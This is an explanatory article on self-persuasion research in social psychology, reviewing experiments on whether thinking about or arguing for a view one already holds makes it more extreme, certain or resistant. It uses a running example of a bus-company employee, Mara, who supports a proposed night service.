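# How arguing for a view you already hold can harden it

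## What does it mean for a view already held to harden?

Self-persuasion is a change in a person's attitude that comes from arguments the person produced. As Abeywickrama (2020) explains in *Pro-Attitudinal Advocacy, Depolarization, and Communicative Intentions*, the source of the message and its recipient are the same person, who may think the reasons up silently, write them in a letter or deliver them to an audience. Social psychologists have studied the effect since the 1950s. Some of this work concerns people who already lean towards a view and then come up with reasons for it. They often become more extreme, more certain or harder to persuade, but evidence for one of these outcomes is not automatically evidence for the others.

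### Attitude, extremity, certainty, resistance

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a thing, policy or person. Its object can be as concrete as a toaster or as abstract as a political orientation (Fowlie, 2020, *A Subjective Measure of Attitude Extremity*). Researchers usually ask people to rate their attitude on a numerical scale, such as one from −3 (firmly against) to +3 (firmly in favour), with 0 as neutral. Suppose a city bus company is considering a night service, and Mara, who works there, rates the idea +1. She thinks passengers would benefit, but she worries that there are too few drivers.

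Extremity is the distance between an attitude and the neutral point. Mara's is 1, and so is that of a colleague who rates the night service −1. Extremity has no direction, which means that a rise in it need not be good news for the original view. If Mara went from +1 to −2 her extremity would double, and she would also have changed sides. Attitude polarization is the narrower term: it covers only movement further in the direction a person already leaned, such as from +1 to +2. (In newspapers "polarization" usually means a society splitting into camps. Here it happens to one person.)

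Certainty is how sure a person is that their attitude is correct. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, calls it a "metacognitive tag" because it is a judgement about another judgement. Researchers can't observe certainty directly, so they ask people to rate it. Mara, for example, might answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Resistance is how little an attitude moves when someone later argues against it. Suppose the drivers' union circulates a memo with the best case against night buses. Mara reads it, and her attitude drops from +1 to 0.

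Any of these can change while the others stay put:

| | Rating of the night service | Certainty (1 to 7) | Rating after the union's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at the start | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| Only extremity rises | +2 | 4 | +1 |
| Only certainty rises | +1 | 6 | 0 |
| Only resistance rises | +1 | 4 | +1 |

After reading the memo, the more extreme Mara and the more resistant Mara are both at +1. The more extreme Mara dropped a full point to get there, while the more resistant Mara didn't move, so a rating taken after an attack means little without the rating taken before it.

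"Hardening" loosely means a rise in any of the three. In real people they tend to rise together, and attitudes held with more certainty generally resist attack better. But they can also change separately. The review describes an experiment in which Tormala and Petty asked participants to argue against a message. They told some participants that its arguments were strong and others that its arguments were weak, although everybody got the same message. Nobody's attitude moved towards the message, but those who believed they had resisted strong arguments ended up more certain of their attitude than those who believed they had resisted weak ones. A researcher who had collected only attitude ratings would have missed this difference.

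A view can also become more extreme without becoming harder to change. Fowlie compared the extremity that a researcher calculates from a rating with how extreme people feel their own view to be. The two can differ a great deal. For example, someone who condemns slavery at the very end of the scale may not think of that as an extreme opinion. In Fowlie's first study, the two measures were only modestly correlated and had opposite effects on resistance to persuasion. So when a study reports that people became more extreme, it matters which kind of extremity the researcher measured.

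Psychologists group all of this under attitude strength. Miller and Peterson, in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, define a strong attitude as one that is stable, resists change, affects how a person processes information and guides behavior. They also complain that social psychologists for many years treated the components of strength as interchangeable. Stability over time is especially easy to confuse with resistance. If Mara is still at +1 next month because nobody has argued with her, her attitude has been stable, but its resistance hasn't been tested.

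Someone who starts with no view and then forms one has not hardened a view. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a study of how people respond to mixed evidence, distinguishes between people who shift from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who shift from neutral to moderate. It counts only the first shift as genuine polarization, which it found to be real but infrequent. The second might better be called "articulating a position".

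### Arguing for one's own side, and against it

Proattitudinal advocacy is arguing for a position on the side you already favour, while counterattitudinal advocacy is arguing for a position you reject. Mara's advocacy is proattitudinal if she makes the case for night buses and counterattitudinal if her manager has her write the union's memo. The classification doesn't depend on the audience. Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012) point out in *Self-Generated Persuasion* that people can persuade themselves while trying to convince somebody else, and can also set out to convince themselves.

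The most famous experiments on self-persuasion concern counterattitudinal advocacy, or arguing against one's own view. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students work through deliberately dull tasks and then tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who got one dollar for saying so later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who got twenty. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable state that arises when what people do clashes with what they think. The students could not take back what they had said, so they brought their attitude into line with it, and those paid twenty dollars had less need to do so because the money justified the lie. This explanation does not apply to Mara, who feels no such clash when she praises a plan she likes. Counterattitudinal advocacy also moves people away from the view they started with, so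 these experiments cannot show that arguing for a view one already holds will harden it. There is less evidence on that question. Abeywickrama calls proattitudinal advocacy "extremely understudied", even though outside the laboratory people argue for their own views far more often than for their opponents'.

A case between these two must be common in working life. Suppose the bus company decides to go ahead and asks Mara to present the plan to the city council without mentioning any reservations. Mara mostly supports the plan. Her own rating is +1, but she has to give a +3 speech that leaves out the shortage of drivers. This is proattitudinal advocacy by definition, because she is arguing for her own side, but she is also leaving out something she believes. How much that matters may depend on her latitude of acceptance, the range of positions she finds acceptable, including ones she would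 not choose.

Partial agreement makes results harder to interpret. When people argue against their own view, discomfort over the clash should weaken it. When they argue for exactly what they think, there is no clash, so any hardening must have another cause, such as the new reasons they have just gathered. Mara partly agrees with her speech, so unease about the missing drivers would push her towards +3, and so would an afternoon spent collecting reasons for night buses. If she moves from +1 to +2 after the speech, that movement alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

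### How researchers measure it

The obvious way to measure hardening is to have people rate their view before and after arguing for it. But averaging the raw ratings can hide the change. If five people start at +1 and five at −1, and after arguing for their own side they are at +2 and −2, everyone has become more extreme but the group average is still 0. Researchers therefore score each person's movement relative to the side they started on.

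A before-and-after comparison still cannot show that arguing caused the change. Participants may have warmed to the subject over time. Stating an attitude can also have an effect, since Brauer (1995) found that repeatedly expressing an attitude accounts for at least part of the polarization seen after group discussions. Researchers therefore need a control group. They randomly assign participants either to argue or to spend the same time on something unrelated, such as a puzzle, and both groups give the same number of ratings. If the average rating rises from 1.0 to 1.6 among the arguers and from 1.0 to 1.2 among the puzzle-solvers, only 0.4 points of the arguers' increase can be attributed to arguing.

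Some experimenters skip the first rating and compare the groups only at the end. This removes any influence of the first rating, and with enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. But without a first rating, the experimenters can't tell whose views became more extreme and whose became more moderate. Abeywickrama's thesis departs from earlier work on proattitudinal advocacy by measuring the same people's views before and after.

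To measure resistance, the researcher gives everybody an opposing message, like the union's memo, after the arguing (or the puzzle) and records how far each person's rating falls. It is best to ask about certainty before this message, because Tormala and Petty found that resisting a message can itself raise certainty.

Finally, researchers can ask people whether they are now more in favour than they used to be. This is easy to do, and tempting when nobody took a rating beforehand. Pollsters do it often. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, collected nearly 200 such questions from two years of American state and national polls.

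### Where the measures mislead

Mara's colleague Tom already rates night buses at +3, the top of the scale, so arguing for them cannot raise his rating. Any effect on him will have to appear in his certainty or his resistance, and a study of people like him will find little polarization even if arguing has a large effect. The labels on the scale can also distort ratings. Fowlie points out that on a scale from "terrible" to "good" the ends are not equally extreme, because "terrible" is the stronger word, so the middle may not be neutral for the people using it.

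Tom's rating is also likely to fall a little the second time, even if his view stays the same. A rating reflects both a settled view and passing influences, such as a good mood or a hasty reading of the question. People who give very high first ratings include a disproportionate number whose ratings such influences pushed up. These influences seldom recur, so the group's second ratings are lower on average. This is regression to the mean, and it can hide hardening completely. If arguing adds half a point to the average rating of a group of strong supporters and regression takes half a point off, the before-and-after comparison shows no change. At the neutral point, random variation has the opposite effect. Someone whose first answer was 0 can only move outward, so any random change in the second answer looks like a rise in extremity.

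The inward drift can be large. Epstein (2025), in *The Geometry of Belief Change*, reanalysed more than 70,000 pairs of answers from three surveys that asked the same people the same questions twice. In the largest, 1,777 Democrats and Republicans rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, read a fact that supported or refuted each claim, and rated it again. When the first rating was above the midpoint and the fact supported the claim, 41% of ratings still fell. Epstein argues that regression to the mean cannot explain all of this and that people tend to move towards the side of the scale with more room. The analysis is from one master's thesis, and the extra effect may or may not hold up. Either way, studies of hardening can correct for the drift with a control group that starts from the same ratings, since that group will drift too.

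People's own reports of change can go wrong in a different way, by showing the change in the wrong group. Graham and Coppock gave survey participants a short profile of a little-known Republican state legislator, including an accusation of sexual harassment against him, and asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants, chosen at random, rated their support after reading the profile either with the accusation or without it. The accusation made practically no difference to Democrats' support (0.02 points on a seven-point scale) but lowered Republicans' support by about two points.

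The groups in that example were small, but the pattern extends beyond it. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the change people reported had the opposite sign to the change the experiment measured. The later *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* did not alter that count. Graham and Coppock's explanation is that people who are asked how their view has changed instead say what their view is. In line with this, the share of people reporting any change was 10 percentage points lower when they could state their position first. Asking people to imagine how they would have answered without the information gave the wrong sign in only 3 of the 20 comparisons.

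If someone asks Mara after her speech whether she is now more in favour of night buses, "yes" may mean only that she is in favour of them. Memory can cause the opposite mistake, where she answers "no" even though her view has hardened. Graham and Coppock cite long-running studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were. If Mara has gone from +1 to +3, she may sincerely believe that she was always strongly in favour.

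Research on polarization also shows this disagreement between reported and measured change. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), Miller, McHoskey and colleagues ran four studies in which people read essays on controversial issues. On capital punishment, participants reported that they had become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after did not show it. Reported polarization was generally stronger among people whose attitudes were extreme to begin with. These people had the least room left to move on the scale, so a real change may not have shown up in their ratings. Or, since they had the most to express, they may have used the question about change to say where they stood. Miller and colleagues then looked at essays that participants wrote afterwards. People who reported polarization did not write particularly strong essays, which somewhat favours the second explanation.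 But people who reported that their views had softened did write relatively weak ones, so the reports carried some information.

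## Does thinking alone make a view more extreme?

Suppose Mara has no speech to give. She rates the night service +1, thinks about it for a minute and a half with nothing to read and nobody to talk to, and then rates it again. If she now answers +2, the change can't be due to new information. Psychologists call this the mere thought effect, in which thinking about a subject without new information makes a person's attitude more extreme (attitude polarization). Anyone who argues for a view also has to think about it, so if thinking is enough to make a view more extreme, some of the apparent effect of arguing may come from thinking about the subject.

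Most of the early evidence comes from Abraham Tesser, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, and his colleagues. In the 1970s they had people rate how much they liked or agreed with something before and after thinking about it briefly. These ratings measure how extreme a view is, but not how certain people are of it or how strongly they resist changing it.

### Tesser's experiments

Sadler and Tesser ran the first of these experiments in 1973. Each participant heard a recording of a supposed partner, who either complimented or criticised them. Some participants then spent time thinking about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Gladding (2008), reviewing this research in *Structure on Attitude Polarization*, reports that people who had time to think rated the likeable partner more favourably, and the dislikeable partner less favourably, than distracted people did.

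Tesser and Conlee (1975) varied the amount of thinking time and used political and social issues and news photographs instead of partners. The longer people thought, the more likely their view was to become more extreme. According to Gladding, polarization rose steadily between 30 and 90 seconds of thought and rose by more between 90 and 180. (The second interval is half as long again as the first, so some of the larger rise may simply reflect the extra time.)

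Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, asked 64 psychology students to judge imaginary people. Each student read 30 cards, each describing one person. The cards had four adjectives for half the students and eight for the other half. The students rated every person from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). The experimenter then picked four people whom the student had rated moderately, two at +3 or +4 and two at −3 or −4, so that the ratings could move in either direction. The student reread one of these cards, gave it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in a general information questionnaire. Then the student rated that person again.

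Tesser and Cowan scored each rating 1 if it had become more extreme and 0 if it had stayed the same or become less extreme. The average score is therefore the share of ratings that became more extreme, which was 52% after thinking and 39% after distraction. Only the 13-point difference can be credited to thinking. Each group had 32 students and 128 ratings, so the difference amounts to about 17 ratings. It was just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, which means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

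This way of scoring ignores views that soften. If thinking only made people less consistent, with as many views moving in as out, the share moving out would rise even though the average view hadn't changed. Tesser and Cowan also report the average movement in points on the 15-point scale. Among students who had read four adjectives, the thinkers moved outwards by 0.53 points and the distracted students moved inwards by 0.34. Among students who had read eight, both groups moved inwards by about 0.13. So thinking moved the average view outwards only when the students knew very little about the person.

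Part of the gap could still come from the questionnaire. A distracted student may forget some of the thoughts behind the first rating and end up with a milder view, in which case the distracted group would not be a neutral comparison. Tesser and Cowan raise this possibility in a footnote and reject it, because earlier research suggests that people are more likely to forget thoughts that clash with their view than thoughts that fit it. Their argument is fair, but they didn't test it in this experiment.

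Two other experiments showed that the size of the effect depends on what people are thinking about. In 1976 Tesser had participants judge pictures of paintings and then think about them, with the pictures either still in the room or gone. According to Gladding, views became most extreme when the pictures were gone, less so when people could still see them, and least after distraction. In 1977 Tesser and Leone tested whether people need to know something about a subject before thinking about it makes their views more extreme. According to Lu (2015), in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, thinking made women's views of women's fashion more extreme but not their views of football, and for men it was the other way round.

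### Do people fill in the picture from what they know?

In Tesser's own explanation, thinking changes what people believe. When Mara thinks about the night service, she draws on a schema, an organised body of knowledge about some kind of thing, including expectations about which features go together. Her schema for bus routes leads her to new thoughts, such as that hospital staff finish late and so would use the service. It also helps her interpret facts that could count for or against the plan. Quiet streets at night could mean few passengers or punctual buses, and because she likes the plan she may settle on punctual buses. She may also stop considering facts that don't fit, such as the shortage of drivers. Her beliefs about the plan become more one-sided, and so her view of it becomes more favourable.

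Several of Tesser's results fit this account. It explains why women polarized on fashion and men on football, if women knew more about fashion and men knew more about football. It also explains the results with paintings, because people can make up less about a picture while they can still see it. In another experiment, Tesser and Cowan (1977) gave people short lists of adjectives, some of which included an ambiguous one. According to Brace's *Individual Differences in Perception of People* (2008), people tended to take the ambiguous adjective as positive after reading two positive ones, and as negative after reading two negative ones. Lu adds that thinking polarized views more when the clashing information was ambiguous enough to reinterpret.

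Tesser and Danheiser (1978) told some participants that they would cooperate with a partner and others that they would compete. According to Ford (2007), in *Attitude Change and Need for Cognition*, those who expected to cooperate ended up with a more favourable view of both likeable and dislikeable partners than those who expected to compete. This is easier to explain if people draw on whatever knowledge the situation brings to mind than if thinking simply amplifies what they already feel, since someone about to cooperate with a partner will be looking for a good colleague.

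Two of Tesser's findings seem to conflict. Students polarized more when they had read fewer adjectives describing a person, yet women polarized more on fashion, a subject they presumably knew better. The likely explanation is that these are different kinds of information. Each adjective rules out some possibilities about that particular person, while general knowledge about people supplies the material for filling in what the adjectives leave open. So there should be most room for polarization when someone knows a lot about a subject in general and little about the particular case.

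Other researchers soon found exceptions to Tesser's claim about knowledge. Linville (1982) showed that people with simpler schemas sometimes hold more extreme views. In reply, Millar and Tesser (1986) found that a more complex schema led to more polarization only when people were strongly committed to it, which made its dimensions line up with each other. (In Mara's case, whatever is good for passengers would also look good for the budget and for the drivers.) *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change* (1980) challenges Tesser's explanation more directly. Participants rated 35 sets of six traits, reread one set, thought about the person it described, wrote down their impression and rated the person again. Then they did the same with a second set. People who thought in more complex ways were no more likely to become more extreme.

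Millar and Tesser's version can accommodate that result because it no longer treats complexity as enough on its own. But if a schema polarizes people only when its parts line up, it is easy to explain any failed experiment by saying that the parts didn't line up, unless somebody measured this beforehand. Chaiken and Yates (1985) measured something close to it. *Self Generated Attitude Change* (Fowler, 2007) reports that they first identified people whose feelings and beliefs about an issue were consistent with each other, then had participants read essays on capital punishment or censorship and write their own. The people with consistent attitudes polarized more and were more likely to argue against information that didn't fit. This supports the revised explanation, although the participants did more than think, since they also read other people's essays.

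### Do agreeing thoughts pile up?

A simpler explanation, without schemas, is that people who already lean one way think of more points on that side than on the other, and the points add up. Sadler and Tesser found some evidence for this in 1973 when they asked participants to list their thoughts about the partner. Those who had been thinking about the partner listed more thoughts that agreed with their view than distracted participants did, but no more that went against it.

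A toy calculation, which nobody has fitted to data, can illustrate how one-sided Mara's thoughts would have to be to harden her view. Suppose that her opinion is a weighted average of her starting view and her new thoughts. Her starting view is +1 and has a weight of 2. She then has eight thoughts about the night service, each with a weight of 1, and each either strongly in favour (+3) or strongly against (−3). If six are in favour and two are against, the total weight is 10 and her new view is (2 × 1 + 6 × 3 − 2 × 3) / 10 = 1.4, which is more extreme than her starting view.

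| Favourable thoughts (out of 8) | Mara's new view |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

Five of Mara's eight thoughts favoured the plan, but her view still softened. New thoughts pull a view towards their own average, so hers would have made her view more extreme only if their average had been above her starting point of +1. In this example, that required more than two-thirds of her thoughts to be favourable. If she had started at +2, it would have required more than five-sixths.

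Giving her starting view more weight would make her move less, but it wouldn't change the direction. Extra thinking time also makes little difference if the mix of thoughts stays the same. When three-quarters of her thoughts are favourable, eight thoughts take her to 1.4 and sixteen take her to 1.44, and she can never get past 1.5. But Tesser and Conlee found more polarization after three minutes of thinking than after one and a half. If people do average their thoughts this way, a large gain that late would probably mean that their thoughts become more one-sided as they go on.

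People may add up their thoughts instead of averaging them. If so, each favourable thought strengthens the view, and a bare majority of favourable thoughts is enough to harden it. How one-sided the thoughts must be therefore depends on whether people add or average, and the experiments on thinking time don't show which they do.

Tesser and Cowan compared four adjectives with eight to test whether new thoughts make the difference. They reasoned that it is easier to come up with new thoughts that fit four adjectives than new thoughts that fit eight. Those thoughts should also be less repetitive, so each should have more effect. The ratings matched their prediction, but averaging could produce the same pattern. If each adjective carries some weight, a couple of new thoughts will move an impression built on four adjectives further than one built on eight, even if students in both groups had the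 same number of new thoughts.

After the second rating, they also asked the students to write down their thoughts. Contrary to the prediction, thinking had no detectable effect on the number of thoughts, or on how many agreed or disagreed with the student's view. Tesser and Cowan blame the measure. Students had unlimited time to write, so they could include thoughts that hadn't occurred to them before they gave the rating. Students also reported that writing the list changed their feelings, more so if they had been distracted, which suggests that the distracted students were catching up on thinking they had missed. These are plausible reasons to distrust the lists, but the experiment was meant to test the explanation and gives it no direct support, and Tesser and Cowan call their evidence on this point indirect.

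Gladding later limited the listing to five minutes and asked participants to write down only what they had thought during the thinking period. On average, 69% of the thoughts they listed agreed with their initial view, whether they had thought for 30 seconds or 90, and their views hardly became more extreme on average. From the toy calculation, we would expect something like this, since 69% is only just over two-thirds. But Gladding's participants started from different ratings than Mara, and nobody measured how strong each thought was.

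### Do people just repeat their verdict?

Mara may have no new thoughts at all and simply tell herself several times that night buses are a good idea. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suggested that such repetition could account for Tesser's results. They acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that people silently repeat their verdicts while thinking. They tested instead whether repeatedly expressing a view makes it more extreme.

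As Brauer notes, earlier experiments had found that views can become more extreme when people merely encounter the same object repeatedly. But in an experiment by Powell and Fazio (1984), repeating an attitude made it more accessible, meaning that it came to mind faster, and had no effect on how extreme it was. Participants had always answered on a numerical scale, and Downing and colleagues suspected that they remembered roughly which number they had given and stuck to it.

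In their first study, 150 students at the University of Colorado gave their views on 15 issues, such as abortion rights, offshore oil drilling and capital punishment. The issues were divided into five sets of three, and each student gave a view on the issues in a given set zero, one, two, four or six times. Half the students gave these answers on a nine-point scale, and the other half circled one of two words, such as "good" or "bad". Then all the students rated the issues, except the set they had not been asked about, on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support".

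Among students who had chosen between two words, the final ratings were more extreme on issues they had answered more often (p = .02). Students who had used the nine-point scale showed no such trend. A significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ, and a direct test of the difference gave p = .08, which is suggestive but misses the usual threshold. Another problem is that the two-word format forced neutral students to pick a side, and they may have stuck with it afterwards.

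To deal with that problem, the second study let people answer in their own words. Sixty-one students saw issues on a screen for nine seconds at a time and said aloud how they felt, having been told that they didn't need to have strong feelings. Issues came up once, three times or five times. The students then rated the issues on the 29-point scale. The average distance from the middle, which could be at most 14, was 7.98 for issues they had not talked about, 7.78 after one answer, 8.20 after three and 9.08 after five. The upward trend was statistically significant, but most of the rise came between three and five answers, so this study gives little evidence that stating a view once or twice makes it more extreme.

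The spoken answers also became slightly more extreme and slightly less elaborate with repetition, according to judges who rated the recordings, although neither trend quite reached significance. This suggests that people may drop qualifications and reasons as they repeat themselves and end up with a more extreme view, which is nearly the opposite of collecting new arguments. Mara's first answer might be "I like it, but I'm worried about the drivers", and by her fifth she might just say "I like it".

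In their third study, Downing and colleagues tested whether the effect of repetition was specific to opinions. They showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades between red and blue, each three, five or eight times, and the students described the colour aloud or chose between "red" and "blue". Later the students saw the characters in black and recalled their colours on a nine-point scale. They remembered the characters they had seen more often as closer to pure red or pure blue. People don't hold opinions about how purple a character is, so the result shows that repeated judgements can become more extreme without reasons or motives. Part of the effect may come from memory, since people who have forgotten a colour might well guess near the middle of the scale. Downing and colleagues warn that the analogy with attitudes is limited, and they suspect that the effect of repetition on attitudes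 fades over time.

### Which explanation fits best?

Repetition explains why more thinking time could make a view more extreme, since people have more time to repeat their verdict to themselves. It also explains why Tesser and Cowan found no difference in the thoughts people listed. But it doesn't explain why the number of adjectives should matter, since thinking "I like her" takes as long after reading four adjectives as after eight. It also doesn't explain why people polarized more when the paintings were out of sight. Seeing a painting should, if anything, remind people of their verdict. The fashion and football results are easier to explain by repetition, because people may have no clear verdict to repeat on a subject they know little about.

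Filling in from one's own knowledge explains more of the variation between Tesser's experiments than repetition does. But as Lu points out, researchers mostly inferred that people fill in from this same variation, because mental changes are hard to measure directly. The idea that agreeing thoughts accumulate fits Sadler and Tesser's lists but not Tesser and Cowan's. It also explains little about where the thoughts come from, so accumulation may be better regarded as one step in filling in than as a rival explanation.

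The explanations can all be true. Mara might fill in missing details during the first minute and repeat her conclusion during the next. Lu also cites Clarkson, Tormala and Leone (2011), who found that people's confidence in their own thoughts plays a separate part.

### Do later studies find the same effect?

Researchers have reported the effect for many subjects besides partners and politics, including risky actions and people's views of themselves. But some later experiments failed to find that more thinking time leads to more polarization, which is one of the effect's central features. Four of these experiments come from student papers at the University of North Florida, by Gladding, Ford, Fowler and Brace, who all had the same supervisor. They closely followed the established procedure. Participants rated a series of issues or descriptions, thought about four they had rated moderately,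 and then rated those again.

| Study | Students recruited | What they thought about | Thinking times | Did longer thought polarize more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 151 | Groups presented as freedom fighters or rebel insurgents | 45 or 90 seconds | No (slightly less, but not significantly) |
| Fowler | 162 | Political, social and campus issues | 45 or 90 seconds | No |
| Brace | 123 | Individuals or groups presented as rebel insurgents | 30 or 90 seconds | No |
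| Gladding | 159 | International issues | 30 or 90 seconds | No |

None of these studies had a distracted group. Every participant thought for at least 30 seconds, so the results can't show that thinking has no effect compared with not thinking. Most of the change may happen in those first 30 seconds. The results do contradict Tesser and Conlee's finding that polarization keeps rising between 30 and 90 seconds. The studies are student papers from a single laboratory, which is a reason for caution, but together they had almost 600 participants, more than nine times as many as Tesser and Cowan had.

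Two of the student papers also found that thinking does not always make a view more extreme. Brace's participants first rated people described by sets of adjectives, then had to imagine them as rebel insurgents. After they had thought about this, initially unfavourable views became more unfavourable, but initially favourable views became less favourable. In Ford's experiment, favourable impressions became more favourable when participants had to think of the group as freedom fighters and less favourable when they had to think of it as rebel insurgents. Unfavourable impressions became more unfavourable under both names. The names were new information, so neither experiment is a pure test of mere thought. Still, the results are easier to explain if people add details from what they already know than if they just repeat their first judgement.

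The effect of thinking also seems to depend on who is doing it and what they are told to do. Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Lu describes experiments in which people low in it polarized more than people high in it, but only when the experimenter told them to think about the subject. When experimenters gave people time but no such instruction, those high in need for cognition polarized more, possibly because people who like thinking do it unprompted while others need to be told. Ford, who did give the instruction, found no overall effect of need for cognition. The kind of thinking may also matter. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (2005) summarises the literature as predicting that mere thought polarizes attitudes and that analysing one's reasons does the opposite.

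A rough calculation from Tesser and Cowan's published test statistic puts the difference between thinking and distraction at about half a standard deviation (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary). With only 64 students, the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a full standard deviation. For students who had read four adjectives, the same calculation gives more than a full standard deviation, which would be an enormous effect for 90 seconds of thought. That estimate comes from only 16 students in each group, and small studies that find significant results tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. In Gladding's experiment, the groups with 30 and 90 seconds differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation, give or take roughly three-tenths. The extra minute is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, but it could have a modest one.

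None of the experiments from Sadler and Tesser's to Gladding's was a large preregistered replication, with the hypothesis and planned analysis published before data collection. Such a study would need a distracted group and several thinking times, and it would have to report the average movement in points as well as the share of views that became more extreme. A group that neither thinks on instruction nor fills in a questionnaire would also help show whether thinking hardens views or distraction softens them. Until then, the best-supported claim is that a minute or two of thought can make a moderate view somewhat more extreme, particularly when people know the subject but have few facts about the case, though it often doesn't.

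## Does arguing for your own side change your own mind?

When Mara just thinks about night buses, the shortage of drivers can cross her mind as easily as the hospital staff who finish late, but to write a speech in favour of the buses she only needs reasons for them. In the toy calculation, her view became more extreme only when more than two-thirds of her thoughts were favourable, and it went from +1 to +2.6 when all eight were. Someone who argues for one side will come up with nearly all favourable thoughts, so if people average their thoughts, arguing for your own side should harden a view more reliably than just thinking about it.

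Hardly any experiments have tested this directly. Most instead compare arguments people make with arguments they receive, or one way of arguing with another.

### Do people believe their own arguments more than other people's?

In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had people take turns giving talks. According to *How To Make People Change Their Own Minds*, one participant spoke while two listened, and then one of the listeners gave a talk on a different topic. On average, people were more convinced by a talk when they gave it than when they heard it. Because participants took turns, it is unlikely that the speakers were just easier to persuade.

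*Helping made easy*, a later paper on self-persuasion, cites this experiment alongside one from 1968 by Greenwald and Albert, who found that people accept arguments they improvise more readily than arguments they receive. Linder and Worchel (1970) gave each participant between one and five steps of a seven-step argument that cigarettes cause cancer and asked them to supply the rest. The more steps people supplied, the more they accepted the conclusion. The experimenters corrected any mistakes, so everyone finished with a sound argument.

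These results don't fit well with the idea that a message persuades people to the extent that they learn and remember its content. Greenwald (1968) questioned that idea in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* and put more weight on the thoughts a message prompts in its audience. On that view, it makes sense that people find their own arguments persuasive, since those arguments are already their own thoughts.

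Loman, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, set out the three reasons researchers usually give for the advantage of self-made arguments. First, people who come up with their own arguments choose the ones they find most compelling. Mara will talk about late shifts at the hospital, while a leaflet by someone else might focus on tourism. Second, people notice and correct for outside influence more than their own influence on themselves. If the bus manufacturer praises night buses, Mara will take into account that it sells buses. *Self-persuasion as marketing technique* makes the same point about consumers, and adds that the advantage depends on how involved people are with the subject. The third reason is reactance, the urge to push back when somebody seems to be restricting your freedom to decide, which nobody is doing when Mara thinks up the reasons herself.

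Suspicion and reactance should matter much less when people already agree. Mara has little reason to resist a leaflet that praises a plan she likes. On her own side, the gap between making an argument and receiving one should therefore be smaller, and fit probably explains most of it.

An experiment at a Dutch zoo comes close to testing this. Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020), in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, studied a rule against luring the monkeys that roam among the visitors. On different mornings, visitors passed signs with three reasons for the rule, a sign reading "Why should you not lure the monkeys?", the reasons and then the question, or no extra signs. Observers dressed as visitors counted how many people broke the rule, and the researchers asked other visitors to rate the rule's importance from 1 to 7.

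| Signs | Visitors who lured monkeys | Rated importance of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.63 |
| Reasons | 7% | 5.85 |
| Question | 7% | 6.05 |
| Reasons, then question | 11% | 6.02 |

The average visitor rated the rule well above the middle of the scale even without extra signs, so most people who answered the question were giving reasons for a rule they already supported. The question and the ready-made reasons reduced luring equally. Only visitors who saw the question alone rated the rule as significantly more important than visitors who saw no signs did, and the difference was barely significant (p = .047). Their ratings were not significantly higher than those of visitors who had read the reasons, so the zoo results are consistent with either a small advantage for self-made arguments or none. The researchers also changed the signs between mornings instead of assigning individual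 visitors at random, so differences between the mornings could have affected the results, although the researchers chose days with similar weather and crowds.

In an experiment of their own, Loman and colleagues had 149 people taste beer in a laboratory that looked like a bar. Some saw a poster with the question "Why do you have to drink less alcohol?", some saw one with the statement "You have to drink less alcohol!", and a control group saw neither. The posters made no difference to how much people drank. This isn't strong evidence against self-persuasion, because 51 of the 116 people asked about the poster said they hadn't seen one. But Loman and colleagues also warn that most earlier studies of self-persuasion through posters and similar media were too small to be conclusive.

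### Does it matter whom you are trying to convince?

Briñol and colleagues suspected that how far people persuade themselves depends on both whom they are trying to convince and which side they are arguing for. In four studies, participants came up with arguments for a position they favoured or one they opposed, to convince either themselves or someone else.

When people argued for their own side, they persuaded themselves more if they were trying to convince someone else than if they were trying to convince themselves. The reverse was true when they argued against their own view.

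Briñol and colleagues explain this by how much effort people expect persuasion to take. Mara already supports night buses, so convincing herself looks easy and she won't try very hard. A city councillor might need more convincing, so Mara works harder on her arguments, and that extra work persuades her too. If she had to argue against night buses, she would be harder to convince than a stranger, who might have no view at all.

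| | Convincing yourself | Convincing someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for your own side | Seems easy, so less effort and less self-persuasion | Seems harder, so more effort and more self-persuasion |
| Arguing against your own view | Seems hard, so more effort and more self-persuasion | Seems easier, so less effort and less self-persuasion |

When people argued for their own side, trying to persuade themselves affected them less than trying to persuade someone else. This predicted result is surprising, since one might expect people to be most affected when they set out to change their own minds. Reactance and suspicion can't easily explain the reversal, because people made all the arguments themselves. A general preference for having an audience can't explain it either, because it would have made the other person the more effective target in both rows of the table.

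At work, people who argue for a view they already hold are nearly always trying to convince others rather than themselves. This situation corresponds to the top right cell of the table, where arguing for one's own side had the larger effect.

The effort explanation has weaker support than the reversal does. Researchers typically ask people how hard they worked on their arguments, then check whether those who report more effort also changed their views more. But someone who has just become keener on night buses may remember having tried harder than they did. A more convincing test would vary the effort directly, for example by telling some people that their audience is easy to win over and others that it is very sceptical. It is also unclear why effort would make people more convinced. People who try harder may find better reasons, or they may conclude that reasons which took so much work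 must be good.

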